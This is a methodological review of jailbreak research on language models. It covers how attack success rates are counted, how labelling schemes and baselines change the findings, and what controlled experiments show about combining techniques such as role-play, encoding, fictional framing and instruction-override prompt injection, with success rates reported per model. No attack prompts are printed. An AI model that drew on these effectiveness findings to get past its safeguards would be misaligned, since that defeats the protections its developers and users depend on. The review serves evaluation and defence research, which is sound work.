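# Combined attack techniques on language models and what single labels leave uncounted

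## Jailbreak techniques, harm categories and the labels put on them

Companies that release large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse some requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions or a stranger's home address. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model produce content it would normally refuse. The attacker needs no access to the model's code, only to the text box that every user types into. A technique is one recognisable way of altering a request to get past the safeguards, such as casting the model as a character in a story (role-play) or writing the request in a cipher (encoding). Attackers often use a combination, meaning two or more techniques in the same prompt or conversation.

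Jailbreaks still work, but their effect varies by model. For the industry consortium MLCommons, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests to eight models with downloadable weights, both plainly and as jailbreaks (*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*). The models gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of the plain requests and 18.65% of the jailbreak versions. Among the three smaller models, the rate rose by an average of about 21 percentage points. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreak versions, and the team could not tell whether these models had recognized the jailbreaks, failed to understand them, or been graded incorrectly.

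"Jailbreak" used to have a looser meaning. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, 2023) applied it to any malicious input meant to pull a model away from its developer's purpose. In the paper's example, a user jailbreaks an English-to-Spanish translation app by getting it to produce Hindi. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026), which laid the groundwork for the MLCommons benchmark, uses the word only for getting round safety rules and treats jailbreaking as a special case of "prompt injection".

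### What a red-team dataset contains

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. People who red team language models usually work from a dataset or produce one. A full record contains the seed prompt (the plain harmful request before anyone applies a technique), the attack prompt made from it, the model's answer, a judgment on whether the attack succeeded, and labels that sort the item into categories.

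People make jailbreak datasets in very different ways. The MLCommons benchmark starts from 264 seed prompts, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm, and uses software to apply each technique to them. For *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) gave 48 master's students two hours each to attack an Italian language model in conversation. This produced 1,364 dialogues, with about three attack prompts in each.

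Many datasets are also built from older ones. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or reuse datasets. Ten had reused existing datasets, often adopting the definitions of harm that came with the data. One interviewee removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a well-known dataset, because he disagreed with their labels. Others rarely questioned what they had inherited, so a label can be years older than the study that reports a count of it.

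### How to compute an attack success rate

The main figure reported is usually the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that a judge counts as producing the harmful content sought. The judge can be a person, a trained classifier or another language model, and the choice can greatly change the score. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues showed that attacks translated into languages such as Zulu scored 96.0% with a judge that only looked for refusal phrases and 2.7% with a language model that graded the content.

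Studies also differ in what they count as an attempt when they calculate the attack success rate (ASR). MLCommons divides the number of unsafe answers under attack by the number of all answers under attack. Many other studies count goals, where a goal is one seed prompt and succeeds if the judge marks any answer to it as a success. If ten seed prompts are tried five times each, and eight of the fifty answers succeed across five different seed prompts, the ASR is 16% by answers and 50% by goals.

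When success is counted by goal, an attacker can raise the success rate just by making more attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues point out that when p is 1%, ninety attempts raise this chance to about 60%, although no single attempt is more likely to succeed.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that a 2023 study had compared two jailbreak methods using different numbers of attempts. The study reported success rates of 89% for one method and 31% for the other, but it took the best of 392 answers per request for the first and a single answer for the second. The team then sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak prompt, to the model Llama 2 7B fifty times each with the randomness turned up. For 83% of the requests,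 at least one answer counted as a success. That figure is partly unreliable because some of the "harmful" questions were innocuous, such as one about how adult websites sell subscriptions. An earlier study had got 31% from the same requests with one attempt each, so most of the increase to 83% probably came from repeated attempts.

### How the attacker asked, and what the attacker wanted

A technique label records how the attacker asked. The category of harm that the prompt or answer concerns, such as privacy violation, hate or violent crime, is recorded by a harm label. Rao and colleagues called the two kinds of label "orthogonal" in 2023, because one technique can be used for many kinds of harm and many techniques can lead to the same harm. The MLCommons papers make the same distinction, using the terms "attack" and "hazard".

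In one task of the Italian experiment, students had to get the model to reveal a hidden word. A similar invented example shows how several labels can apply to one item. Suppose a shop's chatbot has been told to keep the nickname of a customer, Mr Plum, private.

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Seed prompt | A request for Mr Plum's nickname and a rude rhyme about him |
| Attack prompt | The same request, with the model cast as a character in a story, a claim of urgency, and a demand for the reply in reversed letters |
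| Answer | The nickname in reversed letters, but no rhyme |
| Judgment | Success |
| Techniques | Role-play, urgency, encoding |
| Harm categories sought | Privacy, insult |
| Harm category produced | Privacy |

All three technique labels are correct, and so are both labels for the harm sought. The last two rows differ because the attacker wanted two things and got one. Rao and colleagues also separate intent from result. In their scheme, an attack can achieve its intended effect, achieve some other effect, or fail. Not every dataset can record this difference. In the MLCommons method, the attack prompt keeps the harm label of its seed, so the label describes what the attacker asked for, regardless of what the model wrote.

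### Single-label and multi-label schemes

A single-label annotation scheme gives each item exactly one category, while a multi-label scheme gives it every category that applies. The scheme can differ between technique and harm, and an item with one technique label and one harm label is still single-label for both.

Single-label schemes need a rule for choosing one label. MLCommons files each attack under its dominant mechanism. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) describes a vote on harm categories, in which six labelers each propose a category of cyber-attack for a prompt and the majority category becomes its only label. Voting is a sensible way to remove mistakes, but it also discards a valid label when the labelers split four to two because the prompt belongs in both categories.

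A taxonomy can also give combined attacks their own class. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts attacks by the weakness in a model's training that they exploit, and labels any attack that draws on at least two of its three groups "mixed attacks". This label makes it possible to count mixed attacks, but it doesn't show what each one combines. It also misses combinations of techniques that exploit the same weakness, since these stay in an ordinary class.

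Giarrusso and colleagues used multiple labels, marking every technique present in each dialogue. With the eight technique categories in the MLCommons taxonomy, allowing multiple labels raises the number of possible values for an item from eight to 255, one for each non-empty set of categories. In a dataset of ordinary size, most of those combinations will have few or no examples.

### What "coverage" can mean

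Claims that a test set covers the known attacks are common, and they can mean quite different things.

The MLCommons benchmark aims for the weakest form of coverage, in which every category appears at least once. It implements twelve attacks, with at least one from each of the eight categories, but they do not cover all seventeen of the finer mechanisms within those categories. The published figures omit one category because the automatic judge had trouble with the attack representing it.

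A stronger claim is that every pair of categories appears together in some test. Eight categories make 28 pairs, and seventeen mechanisms make 136. A team that applies every technique to every kind of harm has covered all the technique–harm pairs, but may still have no prompt that combines two techniques.

Coverage can also mean that a test set includes each type of attack in proportion to its real use. Suppose role-play attacks succeed 40% of the time and encoding attacks 10%. A test set with equal numbers of each gives an attack success rate (ASR) of 25%. If 90% of real attacks use role-play and the rest use encoding, the ASR in real use is 37%.

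Hardly anyone knows the real proportions of different kinds of attack. One person Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed considered his dataset representative because it had samples from every category of a published list of risks. That is the weakest kind of coverage, and he took it for representativeness, which is the hardest to achieve. Another interviewee said, I think correctly, that no dataset is ever representative, because attacks are "kind of a moving target".

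*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) draws on 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers who were attacking deployed safeguards. The jailbreaks range from single mechanisms to combinations of several. This is good evidence that attackers combine techniques, but because the set was hand-picked, it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

"Coverage" can also refer to successes instead of tests. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, define "union coverage" as the share of seed prompts that at least one version of an attack breaks. They ran an automated attack called PAIR with three templates, based on role-play, logical appeal and appeal to authority. Against Mistral-7B, the best template broke 69 of 100 seed prompts, and at least one of the three broke 88. A defender who used only the best template's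 results would miss the other 19. The study used the techniques in separate prompts, so the result doesn't show how well they work in combination.

### Which counts a single label changes

Giving each item one label instead of several doesn't change the total number of failures or the overall attack success rate (ASR). It can change how many failures are counted in each category, so it matters which counts change, by how much, and who relies on them.

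Some invented numbers make this concrete. A team tests role-play and encoding, separately and together:

| Technique in the prompt | Attempts | Successes | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play only | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Encoding only | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| Both | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| All attempts | 450 | 100 | 22% |

The team has to give each prompt one label, and its choice for the mixed prompts determines which technique has the higher success rate, even though the model is the same. If it files them under role-play, role-play succeeds in 70 of 250 attempts (28%) and encoding in 30 of 200 (15%). If it files them under encoding, role-play drops to 20% and encoding rises to 24%.

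With multiple labels, role-play gets 70 successes and encoding gets 60. These add up to 130 because 30 successes count twice, so the column doesn't show shares of a whole. The category totals still leave out the most striking number in the table, the 60% for the two techniques together. That figure appears only if the team also reports which labels occurred together. Multi-label annotation lets a team count those combinations, but the team can collect the labels and never publish the counts.

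Single labels don't affect decisions that rest on the overall ASR, such as whether a model stays under a fixed limit before release, but they can distort decisions about which defence to build first. Under the first filing rule, encoding appears to be involved in 30 failures, when it was involved in 60. Blocking encoding might not prevent all 60, since role-play alone may have been enough for some of them. Finding out would require a test, because the labels can't show it. Maple and colleagues, in the MLCommons methodology paper, want results by mechanism so that organisations can explain failures and justify their coverage claims to auditors. But single labels don't show an auditor whether anyone tried role-play and encoding together.

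Giving each answer a single harm label most affects people who read only one category. Child-safety experts told the MLCommons team that results for individual models on child sexual exploitation would be valuable to organisations that respond to it. If an answer belongs in both that category and another, but the scheme counts it only in the other, these organisations get a count that is too low, even if the total is accurate.

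None of this matters much if combinations are rare. With two mixed prompts among the 450 instead of fifty, every version of the table would look nearly the same. If combinations are common but succeed no more often than single techniques, the counts for each category change but the success rates barely do. The problem is serious when, as in the table, attackers combine techniques fairly often and the combination succeeds much more often than either technique alone.

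## How to tell whether a combination beats its parts

In the invented test above, role-play succeeds 20% of the time, encoding 15% and the two together 60%, so the combination is clearly stronger than either part. Results are harder to interpret when, for example, technique A succeeds 10% of the time, technique B 20% and the two together 25%, while the plain request never succeeds. Judging that 25% requires a baseline, which is the success rate we would expect if neither technique changed the effect of the other. The difference between the actual rate and the baseline is the interaction.

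### Rival baselines

The lowest baseline is the success rate of the better technique, max(pA, pB), where pA and pB are the rates for A and B alone. Here it is 20%, and the combination beats it by five percentage points. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used this baseline to test pairs of techniques.

A more demanding baseline is the chance that at least one of two separate attempts succeeds, one using A and the other using B. If the attempts are independent, both fail with probability (1 − pA)(1 − pB), so the baseline is 1 − (1 − pA)(1 − pB). With pA = 10% and pB = 20%, this is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%, three percentage points higher than the combination's 25%.

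Adding the separate effects gives an even higher figure. A technique's effect is how much it raises the success rate above p0, the rate for the plain request. Adding both effects to p0 gives pA + pB − p0, which is 30% here because p0 is zero. A researcher could report the same 25% as a gain of five points or a shortfall of five, depending on the baseline.

Pharmacologists have had this argument about drug combinations for decades. At a 1992 conference in Saariselkä, Finland, a group of them gave up on finding one correct baseline and agreed that anyone who claims "synergy" should name the baseline used. Tang, Wennerberg and Aittokallio (2015), in *What is synergy?*, noted a tendency to favour whichever baseline is lower, since it makes synergy easier to find. They proposed that a result above the better single drug, but below the standard predictions for two drugs, should count as no interaction.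 One of those predictions is the 28% formula. The other requires a curve of each drug's effect at different doses, which has no obvious counterpart for role-play. The part of their scheme that carries over to jailbreaks would class 25% as no interaction.

The 28% formula sets too high a bar for combinations of similar techniques. If a technique that succeeds 20% of the time is combined with an exact copy of itself, the formula predicts 36%, although telling a model twice to play a character probably adds very little.

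The formula also makes an assumption about how often both techniques break the same seed prompts, which researchers can check. Some seed prompts are easier than others, so both techniques may break the same ones. Trying the two separately breaks 20% of seed prompts if A only breaks ones that B also breaks, and 30% if they never break the same one. A team with a result for every seed prompt can replace the formula with a count of the prompts that at least one technique broke, which Maple, Kumar and Tapwal measured as "union coverage".

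A combination that beats every baseline can still be less dangerous than one that doesn't. Two techniques that each succeed 1% of the time alone and 6% together beat all three baselines. A pair that succeeds 70% and 5% of the time alone and 71% together beats only the lowest baseline, but it gives a defender more reason to worry.

### Log-odds and ceiling effects

No success rate can exceed 100%, which limits how much combining strong techniques can add. If A succeeds 70% of the time and B 60%, the sum is 130%, and even a combination that never failed would appear to have a negative interaction. At the other extreme, if a model refuses everything, every rate is zero and no interaction can show up.

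Statisticians often avoid this problem by using log-odds. If the success rate is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), so 20% becomes 0.25. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds and have no upper or lower limit. On this scale, a rise from 90% to 95% is as large as a rise from 10% to 19%, since each multiplies the odds by about 2.1. If L stands for log-odds, the baseline is L(pA) + L(pB) − L(p0), converted back into a percentage.

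The log-odds baseline is undefined when the plain request never succeeds, because the log-odds of zero is minus infinity. The table shows the example with the plain request succeeding 5% of the time instead.

| Baseline | Formula | Plain request succeeds 0% | Plain request succeeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better part | max(pA, pB) | 20% | 20% |
| Two separate attempts | 1 − (1 − pA)(1 − pB) | 28% | 28% |
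| Sum of effects | pA + pB − p0 | 30% | 25% |
| Log-odds | L(pA) + L(pB) − L(p0) | undefined | 35% |

With a plain rate of 5%, a combination that succeeds 25% of the time shows no interaction under the additive baseline and a clearly negative one under the log-odds baseline. If the plain rate were 1%, the log-odds baseline would rise to 73%. A sample of 100 seed prompts is barely enough to distinguish 1% from 5%, so log-odds are a poor choice for models that refuse nearly every plain request.

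None of the formulas is wrong. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that when two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must depend on the other on at least one of two scales, differences or ratios. In *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, Rohrer and Arslan give an example with simulated data on a mentoring scheme. Mentoring cut the share of remote employees who quit from 4.5% to 1.1%, and the share of on-site employees who quit from 46.0% to 32.1%. The reduction was far larger for on-site staff in percentage points, but larger for remote staff in log-odds. Rohrer and Arslan advise choosing the scale that fits the decision and also showing the results on any other scale that readers might reasonably use.

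Some interactions remain under any rescaling that keeps the success rates in order. If the combination in the example succeeded only 15% of the time, A would raise the success rate of the plain request but lower that of B, and this reversal would appear on every such scale. The most convincing positive result is a technique that has no effect alone but raises the success rate of another. If the plain request and A each scored 0%, B scored 20% and the two techniques together scored 40%, the first three baselines would all be 20%.

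### The factorial design

For two techniques, all these baselines come from at most four success rates: the plain request, A alone, B alone, and both. A factorial design tests every combination of the factors under study, so it supplies all four. Measured against the sum of effects, the interaction is

I = pAB − pA − pB + p0,

where pAB is the rate for the combination. In the example with a plain rate of zero, I is −5 percentage points.

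Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues used such a design on a harmless task in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026). They gave five older OpenAI models 164 programming problems and varied the required output format, the persona assigned to the model and the urgency of the request, with three levels of each, for 27 versions of every problem. They predicted the result of each full combination by adding the three separate effects to the rate for the plain prompt. On GPT-4o-mini, the combination of a JSON output format, an expert persona and moderate urgency scored 12.2 points below the prediction. The GPT-4.1 models were resistant to this effect, so an interaction found on one model may be absent in another.

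The 12.2 points don't reveal which of the three factors interacted. JSON and the persona might have caused the whole loss between them. To isolate an effect that needs all three factors, a researcher has to subtract the pairwise interactions as well:

pABC − pAB − pAC − pBC + pA + pB + pC − p0.

That takes eight conditions for three techniques, and every further technique doubles the number.

Jadhav and colleagues also warn that each added constraint makes the prompt longer. Jailbreak studies have the same problem, since length alone might account for some of a combination's gain. One possible control is to pad the single-technique prompts with neutral text.

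Every condition should use the same seed prompts, because some prompts succeed far more often than others. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) modelled attack success in log-odds, adjusting for the target model, attack strategy and scenario. The remaining variation between prompts had a standard deviation of 1.92, about three times that between participants. If a typical prompt succeeds 20% of the time, one that is a standard deviation harder succeeds about 4% of the time and one that is a standard deviation easier about 63%. A combination tested on easier prompts than its parts could therefore beat them even if combining the techniques added nothing.

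Using the same seed prompts also allows a paired comparison. Jadhav and colleagues used McNemar's test, which counts only the items where two conditions give different results. Suppose that, out of 100 seed prompts, the combination succeeds on nine where B alone fails, and B alone succeeds on four where the combination fails. The test statistic is (9 − 4)²/(9 + 4) = 1.9, well below the usual threshold of 3.84, so the combination's five-point lead over B could easily be due to chance.

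Estimating an interaction takes more data than that, because the estimate combines the errors in four rates. If each condition in the example had its own 100 prompts, the interaction of −5 points would have a margin of error of about ±13 points. Cutting the margin to ±5 points would take around 670 prompts per condition.

### Persistence

One technique can erase another. If an attacker disguises a request with odd characters and then has a language model paraphrase it, the paraphrasing may remove those characters and leave the target with an ordinary paraphrase. Persistence means that each technique is still recognisable in the final prompt.

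A study that skips this check may count prompts with only one technique as combinations. Suppose a pair succeeds 40% of the time when both techniques persist, but both persist in only 40 of 100 prompts. The other 60 prompts contain one technique and succeed 10% of the time. The overall success rate is 22%, which hides most of the interaction. The 22% still measures how well this way of building prompts works, so both figures are worth reporting.

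Bugnot and colleagues used language-model classifiers, one per technique, to check whether each technique persisted in the combined prompts. They tested the classifiers on 266 combined prompts that they had labelled by hand, and the classifiers averaged 91.67% accuracy. Each pair needs two labels, so if the errors are independent, both labels are right about 84% of the time. Only 5–14% of the ordered pairs, depending on the target model, kept both techniques often enough and also outperformed the better of the two techniques alone.

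This kind of filtering can bias the comparison. Bugnot and colleagues calculated each pair's success rate only over the prompts where both techniques persisted, but compared it with single-technique rates over all 520 seed prompts. If techniques persist more often in simple requests, and simple requests are easier to jailbreak, the comparison favors the pair. Recalculating the single-technique rates over those same filtered prompts would fix this.

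### Judge error

A judge can count a failed attack as a success, which is a false positive, or miss a real success. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge counts, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failures that it counts as successes.

Judges' error rates may differ between combined and single techniques, which could skew the comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that attacks using garbled text may produce more of the confused answers that judges mistake for successes. Combined techniques could easily do the same.

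Suppose a plain request never truly succeeds, A succeeds 10% of the time, and B and the combination each succeed 20% of the time. The judge recognizes 90% of real successes in every condition. It wrongly counts 5% of failures as successes for the plain request and the single techniques, but 20% for the combination. The measured success rates are 5% for the plain request, 13.5% for A, 22% for B and 34% for the combination. The combination therefore appears to beat B alone (22%), the plain rate plus the separate gains from A and B (30.5%), and the chance of at least one success from trying A and B separately (32.5%), although its true success rate is no higher than B's.

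Nguyen and colleagues found a much larger distortion in the translation attack described earlier, which scored 96.0% with keyword matching (a search for refusal phrases) and 2.7% with a stricter judge. That judge was a language model following the StrongREJECT instructions, which reward specific and convincing answers. Across three small models and 50 harmful requests, the attack ranked first of eight by keywords and last by the stricter judge. The team read 50 of one model's answers and found that 31 just translated the request back into English. A combination that includes translation could produce the same false successes.

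Choosing a stricter judge isn't always straightforward, because which judge is stricter can depend on the attack. In the same study, the translation attack had a 62.7% success rate under a trained classifier, far higher than under the StrongREJECT-style judge. For an attack based on nested fiction, the rate was 0% under the classifier and 37.3% under the StrongREJECT-style judge.

The StrongREJECT instructions have some independent support. In September, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels on two sets of answers. The best judge, JADES, splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% and 95.2% of answers, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. StrongREJECT came second, with 89.5% and 93.0% agreement. However, both sets are in English, so the results can't settle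 the dispute over translated attacks. Nguyen and colleagues also applied the instructions with a different model.

Mu's results also show that a judge can produce a fairly accurate total while misjudging many individual answers. In one set of 330 answers, humans counted 73 successes. The judge from a benchmark called JailbreakBench had a precision of 64.7% on this set. Mu's figures imply that it counted about 85 successes, 30 of them wrongly, and missed about 18 real ones. These errors partly cancel, so the judge's ASR is 26%, compared with 22% from the human count. They might not cancel in the same way for a combination and its parts.

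Even a large interaction can depend on doubtful labels. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026), one interaction was +35.0 points but could be anywhere from −10.2 to +64.4, depending on how the doubtful labels are resolved.

### Matching the number of attempts

Extra attempts can look like the effect of a technique. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak. With one attempt per request, no answer passed either keyword matching or a stricter judge. With 100 attempts per request, at the software's default level of randomness, every request had at least one answer that passed keyword matching, and 50% had at least one that passed the stricter judge. The team put the figure at 42% after reading the answers informally. A study that gave a combination 100 attempts and each part only one could therefore find a large "interaction" that came entirely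 from repetition.

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly mark 39.5% of goals as achieved if it judged 50 failed answers for each, assuming its errors are independent.

Changing the attacks' budgets can reverse their ranking. On the model Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat the nested-fiction attack by 64% to 32%. When each attack was limited to five answers per request, nested fiction won by 66% to 16%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

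An attacker's best choice also depends on how many attempts they have. The 28% baseline assumes two attempts with the parts but only one with the combination. If every seed prompt were equally hard and attempts were independent, using B twice would succeed 36% of the time and using the combination twice 44%. An attacker with two attempts would then do best to use the combination both times, even though it fails the test for interaction.

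### The minimum a study must report

A study that compares a combination only with its better part can show that the combination is a better attack. To show that the techniques strengthen each other, it needs to report at least:

- The successes and attempts for the plain request, each technique alone and the combination, on the same model and seed prompts. Epidemiologists have a similar rule in *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, which recommends showing separate and joint effects so that readers can test for different types of interaction.
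- The baseline, and whether the researchers chose it before they saw the results.
- The number of attempts per seed prompt, the rule for stopping, and the result of repeating the plain request equally often.
- The share of combined prompts in which every technique persisted, with the single-technique rates for the same seed prompts.
- The judge's false positives and missed successes, checked against human labels separately for the combination and for each part. One overall accuracy figure isn't enough. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which a judge is 80% accurate on two systems with the same true success rate of 50%, yet it scores one at 60% and the other at 46%.
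- A margin of error for the interaction itself, and the number of combinations tested. If a team tests 132 pairs, as Bugnot and colleagues did, and none has a real interaction, about seven will still pass a test with a 5% false-alarm rate.

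## Controlled experiments on combined techniques

### Why techniques might reinforce each other

Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, traced most jailbreaks to two weaknesses in this training. The first, "competing objectives", is that these goals can conflict. An attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or continuing the text in a very unlikely way. The second, "mismatched generalization", is that a model learns to read from an enormous range of text but learns to refuse from a much narrower set of examples. It may therefore understand a request in an unusual encoding without having learned to refuse such requests.

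Wei and colleagues tested the first idea on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests. A set of rules that prohibited the usual wording of a refusal worked on 25% of them. The reversed rules kept the prompt about as long but worked on none, so length alone can't explain the 25% success rate.

It's easy to see how techniques that use different weaknesses could help each other. An encoding may stop a request from setting off a refusal, and pressure against refusing may help when the encoding isn't enough. The paper's results include a small factorial test of a related idea. The team encoded the request, asked for an encoded answer, or did both:

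| Version | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Encoded request only | 9% | 0% |
| Encoded answer only | 6% | 3% |
| Both | 34% | 38% |

The effect of combining the techniques exceeds the sum of their separate effects by 22 percentage points on GPT-4 and 35 on Claude v1.3. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the model partly deciding whether to refuse as it reads its own answer, which gives a model writing in plain English a second chance to stop. With only 32 requests, the margin of error is about ±22 points for GPT-4 and ±18 for Claude v1.3, so the evidence for this interaction is fairly convincing on Claude and borderline on GPT-4.

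The team also combined an encoding with two techniques based on competing objectives. This combination succeeded on 56% of requests with GPT-4 and 66% with Claude v1.3, compared with 34% and 38% for the best of its three parts. If the parts succeeded independently, trying all three separately would work on about 61% and 48% of requests, so the combination beats three separate attempts only on Claude. Adding further techniques raised the rate on GPT-4 to 94%. The last additions lowered the rate on Claude from 84% to 81%, a difference of one request.

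Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) make a bolder claim for combinations in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*. They attacked gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, using three techniques: a contrast between good and bad examples, an expert persona and a demand that the model assess its own answer. They reported that success rose from 14.3% with one technique to 71.4% with all three. They attribute the increase to overload, arguing that a model handling several tasks at once has less capacity left to judge whether a request is safe.

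The evidence for this is thin. The percentages count categories of harm, so 14.3% is one category out of seven and 71.4% is five. Even if the categories were independent trials, an exact test comparing one success in seven with five in seven gives a p-value of about 0.10. The table has no result for the persona alone or the self-assessment alone, so nobody can calculate the interaction. The contrast and the self-assessment together reached five categories, and adding the persona did not increase that number.

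### Why techniques might cancel

Combining techniques can also weaken an attack by overloading the model. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest model Wei and colleagues tested, their combinations failed because the model couldn't follow them. It misunderstood encoded requests so often that the team marked 91% of outcomes "unclear". Some role-play prompts worked on the same model 97% of the time, and adding the encoding to one of those would probably have made it fail.

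A technique that a model has learned to recognise could similarly weaken a combined attack. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack in the test, and it also refused a harmless request when the team put that request inside the same role-play prompts. If role-play alone causes a refusal, adding other techniques to it may not help the attacker.

A third possibility is that the model complies but gives a poor answer. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this in *The Jailbreak Tax* by making models refuse questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics and biology, and then jailbreaking them. The "tax" is the share of its original accuracy that a model loses when jailbroken. If accuracy falls from 90% to 45%, the tax is 50%. Showing a model many examples of compliance reduced its accuracy very little, but attacks that heavily rewrote the question cut its accuracy in mathematics by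 up to 92%.

If adding a second technique reduces refusals but makes the answers useless, a judge that checks for refusals will record a gain, while one that checks for useful content may record a loss.

Jailbreaks reduce accuracy less in more capable models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a paper from Anthropic, measured an average loss of 33.1% on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% on the much stronger Opus 4.6, using five tests of scientific knowledge and reasoning. Longer jailbreaks reduced accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.69 between the amount of text a jailbreak added and the accuracy lost. Much of the difference between models came from reading ability, since Opus 4.5 could decode ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. The paper didn't compare combinations with their parts, so this evidence is indirect. But it suggests that combinations that fail because they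 confuse an older model might work on a newer one, provided the newer model doesn't refuse them.

### Every ordered pair of twelve techniques

Bugnot and colleagues tested combinations much more systematically. They had a language model rewrite 520 harmful requests using one of twelve common techniques, then rewrite each result using a different one. Because order matters, there are 12 × 11 = 132 pairs, or 68,640 combined prompts for each target model. The targets were DeepSeek's chat model, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. An answer counted as a success only if one classifier labeled it unsafe and another labeled it as doing what the original request asked.

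The team first tried each technique alone. The table gives the success rates for seven of the twelve, and the averages:

| Technique | DeepSeek | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional framing | 63.1% | 69.9% | 46.6% |
| False claims presented as fact | 16.3% | 9.1% | 9.8% |
| Faulty arguments | 14.4% | 12.2% | 13.9% |
| Translation | 6.2% | 24.4% | 4.4% |
| Encryption | 4.0% | 17.6% | 0.4% |
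| Role-play | 8.3% | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| Obfuscation with odd characters | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all twelve | 11.9% | 14.8% | 7.0% |
| Average without fictional framing | 7.3% | 9.8% | 3.4% |

Fictional framing, which puts the request inside a story, scored so much higher than the other techniques that it distorts the averages. No other technique reached 25% on any of the models.

A pair of techniques had to pass two tests. First, both techniques had to persist in enough of the 520 prompts. The team set this threshold separately for each model, at the median across all the pairs, so about half of the pairs failed automatically. Second, the pair had to do better than the stronger of its two techniques did alone, counting only the prompts that kept both.

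Many pairs did not keep both techniques through the rewriting. On DeepSeek, the median pair kept both in 134 of its 520 prompts, or about a quarter. Most pairs that began with obfuscation kept both in none, because the second rewriting removed the odd characters or the characters interfered with it. False claims survived much more often, in about 420 prompts on average. The order of two techniques can therefore determine whether a prompt combines them at all, before any target model sees it.

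Other pairs did badly even when both techniques survived the rewriting. One group combined prompt injection, here an order to ignore earlier instructions, with obfuscation, translation, encryption or paraphrasing. These pairs kept both techniques in 338 prompts on average but succeeded only 0.76% of the time. Used alone, the other four techniques succeeded 5.1% of the time on average across the three models. Adding prompt injection seems to have eliminated most of that success, which fits the idea that a model can detect one technique and refuse the whole prompt.

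Order had a different effect with fictional framing. When it came after a weaker technique, the combination usually worked better than the weaker technique alone but always worse than fictional framing alone. When it came first, the results were generally lower still, so an attacker who already had a fictional prompt would usually have done better to send it unchanged.

Roughly 7 to 18 pairs (5–14%) passed both tests, depending on the model. None improved on its component techniques on all three models. For instance, some pairs that ended with a list of examples for the model to imitate passed on DeepSeek and GPT-3.5 Turbo but failed on GPT-4 Turbo.

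### How much the pair results can bear

The 5–14% figure depends partly on the persistence threshold. Only about 66 pairs per model reached the improvement test, and between a tenth and a little over a quarter of those passed. The pairs that never reached the test count as failures because automatic rewriting damaged them. A person who wrote both techniques into a prompt by hand might avoid that problem, so the figure is a better measure of this automatic method than of combinations in general.

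The improvement test has no margin of error, so any gain counts, however small. If a DeepSeek pair with 134 usable prompts had a true success rate of 16.3%, the same as false claims alone, chance could easily put its measured rate seven points above or below that of the single technique. Some of the 7 to 18 successful pairs probably passed the test by chance.

This weakness strengthens the study's negative result. If every pair were just as good as its better technique, around 30 of the 66 would beat that technique by chance, though somewhat fewer where success rates are close to zero. Bugnot and colleagues found 18 at most. The typical pair that survived the rewriting was therefore worse than its better technique alone.

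The effect of the filtering described earlier is harder to allow for. If it favoured the pairs, they still mostly did worse. But if techniques persist more often in hard requests, the comparison may understate how well the pairs work.

The improvement test also applies the same rule to pairs with very different baselines. Twenty-two of the 132 pairs contain fictional framing and have to beat a success rate between 46.6% and 69.9%, while a pair made of obfuscation and prompt injection has to beat 0.4% at most. A rise from 0.4% to 2% therefore counts as an improvement, but a pair that includes fictional framing and scores 60% on DeepSeek does not. The second pair is a greater threat to a defender, although the first is more informative about how techniques interact.

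One passage in the paper's discussion doesn't fit its results. It lists fictional framing among the techniques that "consistently" produced gains, and gives fictional framing followed by false claims as an example of techniques that work well together. But the results section reports that pairs that start with fictional framing generally do worse than fictional framing alone. There may be an exception on some model, but one exception wouldn't make the gains consistent.

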